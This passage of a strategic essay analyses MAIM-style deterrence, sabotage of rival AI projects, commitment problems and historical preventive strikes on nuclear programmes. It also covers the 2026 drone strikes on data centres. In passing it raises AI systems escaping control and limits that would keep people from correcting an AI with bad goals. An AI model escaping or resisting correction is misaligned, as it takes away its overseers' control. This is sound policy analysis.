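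| What the rival does | Chance that a resolute rival does this | Chance that an irresolute rival does this | Leader's new estimate that the rival is resolute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | 90% | 80% | 53% |
| Open cyberattack on a data centre | 60% | 5% | 92% |

Covert sabotage hardly changes the leader's estimate of a rival's resolve, because it takes few enough resources and carries little enough risk for almost any rival to try. An open attack changes the estimate much more, because an irresolute rival would usually be too afraid of war to launch one. In the earlier game, the leader held back only if it was at least 88 per cent sure that an attack would come, and only the open attack would make it that sure.

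Covert sabotage could even suggest weakness. If only 50 per cent of resolute rivals tried it, because the rest went straight to open attacks, sabotage would lower the leader's estimate of the chance that its rival is resolute to 38 per cent. A covert attack may use up a software flaw that the rival can't exploit again, but the leader can't tell how much the rival gave up without knowing how many other flaws it has found.

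A series of covert attacks, each more damaging than the last and followed by a private warning, would be more convincing than a single attack. Hendrycks and Khoja's ladder might work this way. But the attacker would show its resolve by accepting a growing risk of retaliation, so it is hard for the lower rungs to be both safe and informative.

### Why full information may not prevent a war

Two states might fight even if each knew everything about the other. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) starts with a simple model of bargaining in which this can't happen. Two states dispute a prize worth 1. The attacker would win a war with probability p, and fighting would destroy a share d of the prize, so war is worth p(1 − d) to the attacker. If the defender offers that much, it keeps 1 − p(1 − d), whereas it would expect (1 − p)(1 − d) from a war. The difference is d, so the defender always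 does better by making the offer, however much it has to give up.

Powell objects that this account doesn't make sense of some wars. In the 1930s, Britain was at first unsure how much Hitler wanted. As it grew more certain, it became less willing to satisfy him. A few days before the war, Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, wrote that he couldn't see any way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east.

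The simple model leaves out the future. A commitment problem arises when nobody believes a promise because its maker will later gain by breaking it. Suppose the leader and the rival divide a prize worth 1 every year for ten years. If the rival fights now, it can expect half of every year's prize at a cost of 2:

10 × ½ − 2 = 3.

If it waits a year, the leader's AI will be so powerful that the rival will have to settle for 0.1 a year. Before then, the most the leader can give it is the whole of the first year's prize. Peace is therefore worth at most

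1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9,

and the rival fights.

Both sides understand the situation, and both could do better than fighting. If the leader also loses 2 from the war, each side gets 3 from fighting. A deal that gave the rival 0.4 a year and the leader 0.6 would be worth 4 to the rival and 6 to the leader. But from the second year on, the leader could take 0.9 a year instead of 0.6, and the rival couldn't stop it. The rival knows this in the first year, so it rejects the deal.

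If y is the rival's yearly share after the first year, the rival prefers peace when 1 + 9y is more than 3, so y must be above about 0.22. The leader has to make a believable promise of only a fairly small share, not an equal one. Raising the cost of war from 2 to more than 3.1 would also keep the peace, without any promise.

Powell finds that large, rapid shifts in power underlie several kinds of commitment problem, including preventive war. In the example, the value of the rival's option to fight falls from 3 to 0.9 in a single year, a loss of 2.1, and the leader has only 1 to offer in compensation. If the same loss were spread evenly over three years, the leader could compensate by handing over 0.7 a year. An automated AI research loop could therefore cause a war that a slower route to the same AI would not, because it makes the shift faster.

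Another kind of commitment problem arises when states bargain over something that affects their future strength. Powell's examples are Czechoslovakia in 1938 and the Golan Heights in 1967. Advanced chips may be a modern case, because a state that gets them now can make larger demands later.

States may also fight because keeping the peace is too expensive. In the ten-year example, a believable share of 0.3 a year makes peace worth 3.7 to the rival. If it had to spend 0.1 a year on spies and cyber forces to make sure it got that share, peace would be worth only 2.7, and it would fight. This is a problem for MAIM, because it requires states to watch one another's projects for years and stay ready to sabotage them. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that private information and commitment problems both create a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence,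 with commitment problems the greater danger.

### What would make a promise of restraint credible?

Patell and Guest look for ways the United States could make a believable promise not to threaten other countries' survival, even if it had AI that made threatening them easy. They call breaking such a promise "trampling". The United States might benefit from giving up the option to trample its rivals because they would have less reason to start a preventive war.

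They identify two obstacles. The first, the power shift problem, is that American behaviour now, while other countries can retaliate, may be a poor guide to American behaviour once they can't. The second is that penalties that look large today may become trivial. A deposit worth 5 per cent of the American economy would be worth only 0.5 per cent if AI made the economy ten times larger.

The type shift problem is that a government's aims can change. Voters may elect a more aggressive president, or the same president may find dominance more tempting once it is within reach. In Patell and Guest's model, the rival would lose V if the leader trampled it and c in a preventive war. If p is the chance that a restrained government turns aggressive, the rival stays at peace only if

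p ≤ c/V.

If trampling is five times as bad for the rival as the war, the limit is 20 per cent. Three changes of government, each with a 10 per cent chance of bringing aggressive leaders to power, would create a 27 per cent chance of this happening at least once, which exceeds the limit.

This calculation underestimates the reliability of promises backed by a large penalty. If the penalty for breaking a promise would outweigh anything a government could gain from dominance, even a newly aggressive president would keep it. The calculation applies when the promise depends on the character of the people in office, or when the penalty is too small to restrain their successors.

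Patell and Guest compare four kinds of costly signal.

| Kind of cost | When the state pays | What happens if it keeps its promise | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | It pays nothing | A public vow to respect other countries' sovereignty |
| Sunk cost | Now | It has still paid | Money already spent on making AI systems obey such a vow |
| Instalment cost | Later, once or repeatedly | It still pays | A continuing budget for the same work |
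| Reducible cost | Now | It gets some or all of the money back | A deposit held by another country |

Sunk and instalment costs cannot signal restraint, although sunk costs can make threats believable. Suppose a preventive war would cost the United States 20, and dominance would be worth 60 to an aggressive American government but nothing to a restrained one. The restrained government would pay up to 20 to avoid the war, but the aggressive one would pay up to 80, because peace would also give it the chance to dominate. The aggressive government could therefore match any payment the restrained one was willing to make.

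Tying hands and reducible costs can work because the state loses more by breaking its promise than by keeping it. In the example, a penalty of 60 would restrain even the aggressive government, so the rival wouldn't need to know which kind it faced. But the damage to America's reputation would probably be far smaller than that. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China if the United States gained from it, and foreign governments might no longer be able to punish the United States. Patell and Guest think some penalty would remain, since a country might rather be admired for its wealth than rule as a tyrant, but they doubt it would be enough.

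The strongest kind of promise is a foreclosure guarantee, an action that makes it impossible for a state to trample others. As Schelling wrote, "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". For example, the United States could build only AI systems that cannot design certain weapons, or that refuse to do so no matter who asks.

A promise to limit what AI systems will do faces several difficulties. Developers can't yet make AI systems refuse forbidden tasks reliably. Other states would have to check both that the known systems were limited and that there were no secret ones. An AI that was useful for ordinary science might make discoveries with military uses. A limited system might also help to build a successor without the limits. Developers could try to make each generation of AI pass its limits on to the next, but that might also stop people from correcting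 an AI with bad goals.

### Rules, deposits and weapons that can't fire first

Patell and Guest also propose more modest measures that the United States could start soon. It could write respect for sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that describe how developers want their AI systems to behave. It could appoint military and political leaders with a record of restraint. It could also stop granting "waived" status to programmes for AI-derived weapons, because only a few members and staff of congressional committees receive reports on the highly secret military programmes with that status.

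Congress could demand a larger say in any decision to strike first, but such a law would need careful wording. A 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation involving members of the armed forces that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week. An AI-enabled first strike might involve no soldiers and end much sooner. The rules for covert action also have gaps. In extraordinary circumstances, the president can limit notice to eight congressional leaders and keep renewing that limit.

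Each of these measures would make trampling a little harder, and Patell and Guest hope that several together might be enough to reassure a rival. But a determined president could probably overcome most of them. Some could also backfire. For example, new rules for AI-derived weapons might convince Beijing that the United States was about to have such weapons.

Three more speculative measures would restrain a government more tightly. The first is an escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable and keeps it if the United States attacks. Money would be awkward, because an aggressive government could wait to attack until it got the deposit back. AI chips might work better, because the United States could keep many of them in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, without ever needing them back. If it became powerful enough, it might try to seize them, but the host could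 destroy them as soon as the United States began an attack on anyone.

"Active shields" would be weapons with built-in limits that prevent a first strike. They would have to detect an enemy attack before firing, and each side would want a detection test that it knew how to fool. A missile that disabled itself on entering certain countries' airspace would be simpler, because it would only have to track its own location.

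The third measure, automatic degradation, would disable some of the attacker's own assets if it struck first. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was similar in that United Nations sanctions would return automatically if a party reported a serious breach, unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. If the assets were AI or weapons, a false alarm could disable them and leave an innocent country defenceless. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would now accept any of the three measures.

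### How much trust is enough?

Hendrycks and Khoja think that states can't trust a rival's promise not to use superintelligence against them. Patell and Guest object that this ignores the possibility of deliberately building trust. They accept that their trust-building measures would probably not completely reassure a rival that is certain the United States will gain a decisive strategic advantage and would want to use it to trample others. But they think rivals are likely to be much less certain.

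In the ten-year example, suppose the leader promises the rival 0.4 a year, and the rival expects only 0.1 a year if the leader breaks its word.

- If the rival is sure that power will shift, it needs to see at least a 41 per cent chance that the leader will keep the promise.
- If it sees only a 50 per cent chance of a shift, it needs about 22 per cent. Without a shift, its ability to fight would still be worth 2.5 over the remaining nine years.
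- If it puts the chance of a shift below about 31 per cent, it prefers peace without any promise.

The promise can also be temporary, since a rival that expects to catch up within three years only has to trust the leader for that long.

Hendrycks and Khoja could reasonably reply that MAIM is meant to prevent the shift in power instead of relying on the leader's goodwill afterwards. If the rival can still sabotage the leader's data centres next year, the leader may not be able to cut the rival's share to 0.1. An exposed data centre then works rather like a deposit in escrow, because the leader could lose it.

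MAIM still requires the leader to promise not to harden its data centres and the rival to promise to leave permitted projects alone. The leader's promise is easier to believe than a promise about how a dominant state would behave, but only if hardening is slow and visible enough for the rival to respond in time. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr suggests that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects at all, but he admits that they trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem. Such a pledge would also conflict with MAIM, which relies on the threat of these attacks.

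### What did governments signal in late 2026?

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *ChinaTechNews' U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI (2026)* quotes both governments' announcements. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, while the Chinese government called them an AI dialogue. "Super intelligence" is Donald Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the American name isn't evidence of concern about machines far beyond human ability.

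By 11 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that the dialogue had begun and that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The incident channel was still being set up, according to the Russian state media report *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (Sputnik, 2026).

An insincere government would give up very little by joining talks. If it planned to dominate its rival, it would have good reason to attend and sound reasonable. Suppose 95 per cent of sincere governments and 90 per cent of insincere ones would join. A rival that had put the chance of sincerity at 30 per cent should then raise it only to 31 per cent. Patell and Guest still see value in regular diplomacy because repeated contact can reveal whether a government's aims are changing.

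The incident channel would be easy to open but could be embarrassing to use, since a government that reported an accident might have to admit that its companies had lost control of their AI. A government could also use the channel to pass off sabotage as an accident. But even unverified messages can be useful when both sides want the same thing, and neither wants a war over an escaped AI agent.

A more basic problem is that the governments may not know what happened. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that leading AI companies in both countries don't supply the information the channel would need. No American federal law specifically requires them to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. In the first days after the Hugging Face breach came to light, for example, Washington would have had nothing to report. A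 law requiring companies to report incidents would make the channel more useful. It would also be a more credible signal than opening the channel, because the government would have to overcome resistance at home to pass it.

Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without a person's involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese news agency Xinhua gave a vaguer account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), in which Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. No written statement from the talks mentioned the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. By 28 November, neither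 government had explained how the agreement would work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

A state can break an unwritten promise with almost no penalty if nobody can check whether it was kept. This promise also addresses only part of the problem. It might make an accidental war less likely, but it wouldn't reassure a rival that fears human leaders would deliberately use superintelligence to dominate it. A president who personally ordered an AI-designed first strike would still be keeping the promise. Trump and Xi could still put it in writing. They expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

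Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese users rent in other countries. The restrictions cost American companies sales, so they are better evidence of American priorities than friendly words at a summit. But they don't show whether Washington wants to dominate China. Bessent defended America's lead as protection against dangerous Chinese models, and a restrained government might want a lead for that reason. The restrictions could also make the eventual shift in power larger, and China would then need more reassurance.

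### Refusals, warnings and pauses

At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump rejected "anything to control or stifle" the technology but also said that "we have to be careful", VOA reports. His refusal to slow down doesn't show that he wants to dominate other countries, because a government interested only in economic growth might say the same, and one that was planning to dominate its rivals might try to sound more accommodating.

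Trump's refusal to hold AI back does commit him to some extent, but in a way that makes restraint harder. Because he has told voters and companies that he won't hold AI back, agreeing with Beijing to do so would hurt him politically. China therefore has more reason to doubt that he would make such an agreement. If he did make one publicly, the same political damage would make it more convincing.

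Foreign governments may also read the behaviour of American companies as a signal from Washington. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's success at the board game Go as a sign of American state power. On 22 November, Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote the MAIM proposal and is now Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay doubting that humanity could keep control of a vastly superior intelligence. According to VOA, he called on researchers to depart from the "default path". Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared the essay and called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development. Wang's warning would be a more credible signal if Meta gave up a profitable project because of it, as would Ansari's call if Congress turned it into law.

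A company that pauses its training runs gives up valuable time. If it is four months ahead and its competitors keep working, a two-month pause halves its lead. But a company might pause after an accident just to repair its security, which would be in its interest even if it still intended to race. A rival would learn more from a pause that continued after the repairs, if it could confirm that the chips were idle. Even then, the rival would learn little about the government's intentions unless the government had given up its power to order the company to resume.

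## What do past preventive attacks and war games show?

No state has yet attacked another to stop it from building superintelligence. The closest evidence comes from attacks on nuclear programmes, Iran's strikes on commercial data centres in March 2026, and exercises in which officials and experts act out a crisis over AI. All of it is indirect, and some of the nuclear cases support opposite conclusions.

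### Who would attack, and why?

In *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* (2025), Zachary Burdette and colleagues at RAND worked through three scenarios and judged the probability of war over AI to be low in absolute terms. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the four variables they used: the expected shift in the balance of power, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and how inevitable a conflict with the rival seems.

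The shift in power depends on how fast AI spreads through an economy and an army. If it spreads slowly, a state that is behind has time to copy its rival and less reason to attack. An AI that kept improving itself and changed the military balance within months would not leave that time. An attack is more tempting if the target's AI development depends on a few exposed sites, so Burdette and colleagues suggest making data centres dispersed, hardened and redundant. Even without a war, a government may expect its rival to make excessive demands once the rival is stronger. If it thinks a clash will come anyway, it has less to lose by having it early.

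Frelinger and Mueller also recommend resilience. They want the United States to avoid disaster however AI develops, rather than to win the race or slow it. Resilience would remove the temptation to attack, but it would also remove the deterrent that MAIM depends on.

In the RAND study, leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more than the technology itself. An attack is most likely if leaders think AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting lead for whoever comes first, whether or not they are right. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a problem for anyone who advises governments, because explaining how powerful AI could become might also make leaders more willing to attack. In the earlier sabotage game, the same belief made the leader less willing to stop. A briefing about the power of superintelligence could therefore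 raise the chance of an attack without making the race less likely.

Burdette and colleagues also conclude that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. This is a problem for MAIM, in which the state that is behind attacks. One possible reason is that a state with AGI already knows what the technology can do, while a state without it has to act on a forecast. In the sabotage game, the rival left a project alone if it put the chance of dominance below 20 per cent, and a sceptical government in Beijing could easily estimate a lower chance than that. If Burdette and colleagues are right, a state that holds back also has to worry that the winner will attack it while it tries to catch up, which gives it another reason to race.

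An earlier draft of Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reached the same two conclusions but referred to preventive "war" throughout. The later version calls war improbable and then compares preventive "attacks". This wording allows for the covert sabotage that Hendrycks and his co-authors mostly expect, which might happen fairly often without starting a war.

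### China, Iraq and Syria

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), by Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, uses a dataset of attacks on nuclear programmes between 1941 and 2000, both those carried out and those that governments seriously considered but never made. Without the latter, the dataset would contain mainly attacks that looked likely to succeed. States were more likely to attack, or seriously consider it, when they had fought the target before, when the target was highly autocratic, and when the two countries' foreign policy interests diverged.

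China meets all three conditions as a potential target of the United States, although the two countries last fought more than seventy years ago, in Korea. The United States meets only two as a potential target of China, so if the pattern carried over to AI, an American attack on a Chinese project would be more likely than the reverse. That fits the RAND finding about monopolies if the United States stays ahead. But Fuhrmann and Kreps studied attacks on states without nuclear weapons.

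The American debate about China's nuclear programme is the best-documented case of a government considering a preventive attack and rejecting it. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstructed the debate from declassified documents in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000). In July 1963, the American envoy Averell Harriman sounded out Nikita Khrushchev about stopping the Chinese programme, perhaps by force, but Khrushchev showed no interest. A State Department study in April 1964 estimated that an attack would put China's nuclear plants out of operation for four or five years at best, and concluded that a Chinese bomb would not be dangerous enough to justify the political damage and military risks. That September, Lyndon Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack.

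By late August, satellite photographs had convinced American intelligence analysts that a test site at Lop Nor would be ready in about two months. They still expected no test before the end of the year, because they thought China lacked the material for a bomb. China exploded one on 16 October, using uranium instead of the plutonium the analysts had expected. A government watching a rival's AI project could make the same kind of mistake, tracking the buildings correctly but misjudging the method.

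China went on to build a nuclear arsenal, and the United States learned to deter it. That is some evidence for patience, but a government that expected superintelligence to make its nuclear deterrent useless would object that the comparison assumes deterrence would still work.

Israel faced a similar decision about Iraq and chose to attack. On 7 June 1981, its aircraft destroyed the French-built Osirak reactor, which had not yet started operating, because Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), which draws on Iraqi sources, concludes that the raid forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route but also led it to start a secret weapons programme. A decade later, despite gross inefficiency, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. The 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed stopped it.

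Nobody can say how many years the Osirak raid delayed an Iraqi bomb, because that depends on whether Iraq would have decided to build one without the raid. Suppose that Iraq had a 40 per cent chance of deciding to do so and would have needed eight years, and that the raid raised the chance to 90 per cent and the time to twelve years. These numbers are invented, but they show why people still argue about Osirak. The raid reduces the chance of an Iraqi bomb within ten years from 40 per cent to zero, but raises the chance within fifteen years from 40 to 90 per cent, with the effect reversing at twelve years. A state sabotaging an AI project likewise has to decide how to use the delay before the other side's greater determination outweighs it.

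Attacks don't always provoke the target into trying harder. In September 2007, Israel destroyed a reactor in eastern Syria, and Syria did not rebuild it. Israel kept silent about the raid for more than ten years, which made it easier for the Syrian government to pretend that nothing important had happened. This supports MAIM's preference for quiet sabotage, since a government that can hide a humiliation is under less pressure to respond. But Syria was also a weak state whose programme depended on outside help, and neither is true of the United States or China.

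### Stuxnet and the bombing of Iran

The Stuxnet worm is the closest precedent for the lower rungs of the escalation ladder. It probably broke about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz in 2009 and early 2010. Iran replaced them and kept expanding the plant. In 2012, David Sanger reported in the *New York Times* that American officials had internally estimated the delay to Iran's nuclear programme at eighteen months to two years. Other experts were sceptical, he reported, because Iran's output of enriched uranium had recovered. American officials later blamed Iran for cyberattacks on American banks and the Saudi oil company Aramco.

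Even a delay at the lower estimate would be very useful in a race where the leader is only months ahead. But the attackers spent years preparing the worm for centrifuges whose operation changed little over that time. AI companies constantly change their models and training software, so a worm that took years to prepare might no longer work against them.

Bombing did more visible damage than Stuxnet, but its effect on the programme is even harder to measure. Before June 2025, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited Iranian sites almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. They knew that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a short technical step from the 90 per cent used in weapons. That would be enough for up to ten bombs, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been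 able to verify Iran's stockpile*. Israel began bombing on 13 June, and the United States joined in.

Donald Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the programme. Other American estimates of the setback that summer ranged from a few months, in an early intelligence assessment, to as much as two years, from the Pentagon. The disagreement remains unsettled because Iran has kept inspectors out of the damaged sites. In June 2026, the IAEA could not say where the uranium was or whether Iran had stopped enriching more, according to JNS's *IAEA ‘can’t provide any information’ on Tehran’s enriched uranium*. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, said that month that most people thought the stockpile was still near Isfahan, as The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* reports. By November, the agency had also lost track of 8,599.6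 kilograms of less enriched uranium.

The timing of the attack may have kept inspectors from seeing one enrichment plant. Iran told the IAEA about the new plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, when the bombing began. Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile after losing access*, reports that diplomats suspect the plant is in a network of tunnels that the attackers bombed, but the agency still doesn't know exactly where it is or whether it holds any nuclear material.

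In late February 2026, within nine months of the first strikes, the United States and Israel started another war with Iran. Trump has insisted that its purpose was to prevent an Iranian bomb. The two countries attacked Iranian nuclear sites again, and the heaviest fighting wound down in April without any agreement on the nuclear programme. The need for a second campaign so soon suggests that the first strikes either delayed the programme only briefly or caused a delay that the attackers could not trust, which would leave them in much the same position.

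Iran's actions since the attacks fit a government determined to keep the option of a bomb, but they don't show that it is building one, which Iran denies. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, agreed in Cairo in September 2025 to restore some inspections, and stopped implementing that agreement after the United Nations reimposed sanctions. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that in September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. Diario de Pernambuco's *Relatório da AIEA revela preocupação com as instalações nucleares do Irã* (2026) reports that the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council has said Iran will not send even a particle of enriched material abroad, and that Iran has turned down a Russian offer to remove it. Iran claims to need the uranium for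 nuclear-powered ships and submarines.

The loss of inspections matters most for MAIM, because Hendrycks and his co-authors hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade states to accept them. In Iran, attacks had the opposite effect. Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes, and both rounds of attacks did follow IAEA findings. It now argues that it need not accept full monitoring while the United States threatens to attack. When the United States offered 20 million dollars for information about the programme, Iran complained that the reward might tempt inspectors to spy. This is the transparency–security trade-off that Coe and Vaynman described.

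Defenders of MAIM could answer that a threat nobody has to carry out would not do this damage. That may be true, but Iran was bombed even though inspectors were in its plants almost every day. In the earlier example, a threatened leader should give way only if they think the chance of being attacked after complying is below 25 per cent. A government that saw what happened to Iran may think the chance is higher than that.

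### Drones against data centres

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. The research firm Uptime Institute considers this the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud providers (Tom's Hardware, *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*). Iran was firing drones and missiles at several Gulf states because American and Israeli strikes had killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, the day before (Bisnow, *Iranian Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers*).

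The attack took two of the three zones in Amazon's Emirati region offline. The drones damaged buildings and cut power, and water from fire suppression did further damage in some places. About 60 services were down at first, when Amazon would say only that "objects" had struck a data centre, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. By 3 March, Amazon had fully restored three services and more than a dozen were still disrupted, according to Moho Amer's *Drone Strikes Hit 3 AWS Infrastructure in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reports that the company warned physical damage would make the recovery "prolonged". *Iranian Drone Strikes Disrupt AWS Data Centers in UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reports that disruption continued on 11 March, ten days after the attack.

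Iran confirmed that it had targeted Amazon. Its Revolutionary Guards said they chose the Bahrain site because it did work for the American military, and Iran then threatened other data centres in the region. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE, threatened data centers* adds that the American military uses AWS to run the unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude, but that the military did not disclose whether the attacks affected its operations. The attacks affected banks, payment systems, ride-sharing firms and food delivery.

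The attack supports one claim by Hendrycks and his co-authors, that above-ground data centres are easy to damage. Even a country far weaker than the owner's home country can do it, and without hypersonic missiles. The attack also shows that a government may regard a commercial data centre as a military target, which Wildeford and Delaney thought most governments would find unacceptable.

But Iran was retaliating in a war that had already begun, so it had little left to fear from escalation, whereas the rival in the sabotage game attacks during peace and risks starting a war. The sites ran ordinary business software, so we can't tell from the attack how long a training run or an automated research loop would have stopped. As far as outsiders can tell, the attack also didn't make the United States give anything up. Its main lesson may be that location matters, because American companies are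 building data centres abroad and a rival might see attacking those as less risky than striking American soil.

### What players do in war games

War games let researchers watch people respond to crises that haven't happened. In RAND's exercises, participants advise the American government as AGI approaches. RAND's *Infinite Potential* (2025) covers the Two Moonshots scenario, in which an American company asks the government for support and China might reach AGI first. Players often wanted to help by easing energy rules, encouraging investment and giving the laboratories access to secret data. They also wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage. Players who expected such an advantage favoured more aggressive responses, as Burdette and colleagues would predict.

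It isn't strong independent support, though, because many people in American AI policy have read the same arguments. Rich Girven, of RAND, says the exercises are meant to help governments prepare by showing which decisions and plans they might need, not to predict what will happen. He also describes the players' discussions and hesitations as a growing body of evidence about how people reason under uncertainty. That is fair as a claim about the players, but the exercises are a poor basis for estimating how often Beijing would attack, particularly when Americans play the Chinese.

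Abecassis, whose checklist of conditions for deterrence appeared earlier, has observed that sabotage in tabletop exercises tends to slow AI projects without stopping them. This matches what happened after Osirak and Stuxnet. But the organizers decide how much damage each attack does, so the result may reflect their assumptions about data centres. The players' choices are more informative. If players keep racing after an attack, that suggests delay alone doesn't deter people who believe they are close to winning.

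Researchers can learn more from war games by repeating the same crisis many times and changing one thing. Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer did this with 580 players for *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023). Some groups had a secret way to hack the enemy's nuclear command systems, and some learned that their own systems might be vulnerable. Fear of being hacked gave players no immediate reason to use nuclear weapons first. Players with the hacking tool posed the greater danger because they trusted it too much and planned more aggressive attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces.

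That finding should worry a government with hidden access to its rival's data centres. The game suggests that the better cyber weapons Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend could tempt their owner to do more than it otherwise would. However, the game was about nuclear forces, and nobody has run an AI sabotage game of that size and design.

Even a perfectly realistic game gives little information about rare events if people play it only a few times. If ten games end without a war, the true rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. A hundred games without a war would reduce that limit to 3 per cent. In the sabotage game with a 40 per cent chance of success, deterrence worked only if the risk of war was between 7 and 9 per cent, and measuring a risk that precisely would take thousands of games. The players would also need to fear a war as much as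 real leaders do, and no exercise can create that level of fear.

### Is a data centre like an enrichment plant?

Governments owned all the nuclear programmes in these cases and could order them to stop. Private companies own most of the leading AI projects. This could help deterrence, because investors and insurers may abandon a project after an attack that wouldn't change a president's mind. It could also weaken deterrence, because a government might respond by taking over the project, putting the army in charge of its security and replacing the lost investment. An attack on a cloud company also cuts off customers who have nothing to do with the race, as happened to the banks in the Gulf.

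The trained model, which an attacker most needs to destroy, is also harder to find than enriched uranium. Inspectors can weigh uranium, and they still lost track of 440.9 kilograms of it. A developer can copy a model onto a small stack of disks and keep copies in several cities. Bombing the data centre where engineers trained the model would not destroy those copies or what the engineers had learned.

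Rebuilding could also be much faster, because the stock of AI chips is growing quickly. The table shows how many months an attack would set back a country whose stock doubles every year, assuming it doesn't change its plans for building more.

| What the attacker destroys | Right after the attack | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the chips | 12 | 5 | 2 |
| 90% of the chips | 40 | 10 | 4 |
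| 90% of the chips, and all new supply for two years | 40 | 52 | 64 |

An attack on the chips alone causes a large loss at first, but new deliveries soon far exceed it. The government could also move the surviving chips to its top-priority project. If that project had been using a tenth of the country's chips, and a tenth survived, it could have as many as before, provided it could use them at scattered sites. These figures leave out power stations, buildings and skilled staff, any of which might take longer to replace.

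The last row is much better for MAIM and supports Hendrycks and Khoja's argument about fragile supply chains. Stopping TSMC's chip factories, which are mostly in Taiwan, would do far more lasting harm to an AI programme than hitting data centres. But it would bring a third country into the conflict and deprive much of the world of chips, possibly including the attacker. It would work best early, before the leader had all the chips it needed, but the evidence of a dangerous project would be weakest then.

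The biggest difference is that Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when Israel and the United States attacked them. The United States declined to attack China in 1964, when China had none either. The Soviet Union came closer to attacking a nuclear power's programme in 1969, after border fighting with China. A Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to a Soviet strike on China's nuclear facilities. Moscow didn't attack, even though China had tested its first bomb only five years earlier and had a small arsenal.

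The United States and China, the likely targets in a race to superintelligence, both have far larger nuclear arsenals than China had then, so a peacetime bombing of an American or Chinese data centre looks very unlikely. Those arsenals are much weaker evidence against covert sabotage, since nuclear powers have been breaking into one another's computer networks for decades without going to war over it.

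## Which changes in assumptions reverse the recommended policy?

Two governments could agree about what happened at Osirak and Natanz and still choose opposite policies on AI, because the choice also depends on probabilities and values that historical cases cannot establish. Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gave numerical estimates of some of these probabilities in his December 2025 review of the debate over MAIM.

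### Three claims and their product

Delaney divides the prediction that sabotage will stop a race into three claims, each of which assumes that the earlier ones are true. In these claims, the United States is the leader and China is the rival.

| Claim | Delaney's credence |
|---|---|
| China expects near-total disempowerment if the United States alone has superintelligence | 70% |
| China attacks American AI projects to prevent this | 60% |
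| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

Delaney defines near-total disempowerment as the Communist Party falling from power or China ceasing to be a great power. He counts the second claim as true only if the attacks delay American AI by at least six months. Multiplying the three credences gives about 25 per cent. Moderate disagreement about each claim can change this result substantially. Someone who gave each claim 80 per cent would get 51 per cent, about four times the 12.5 per cent that would result from giving each claim 50 per cent.

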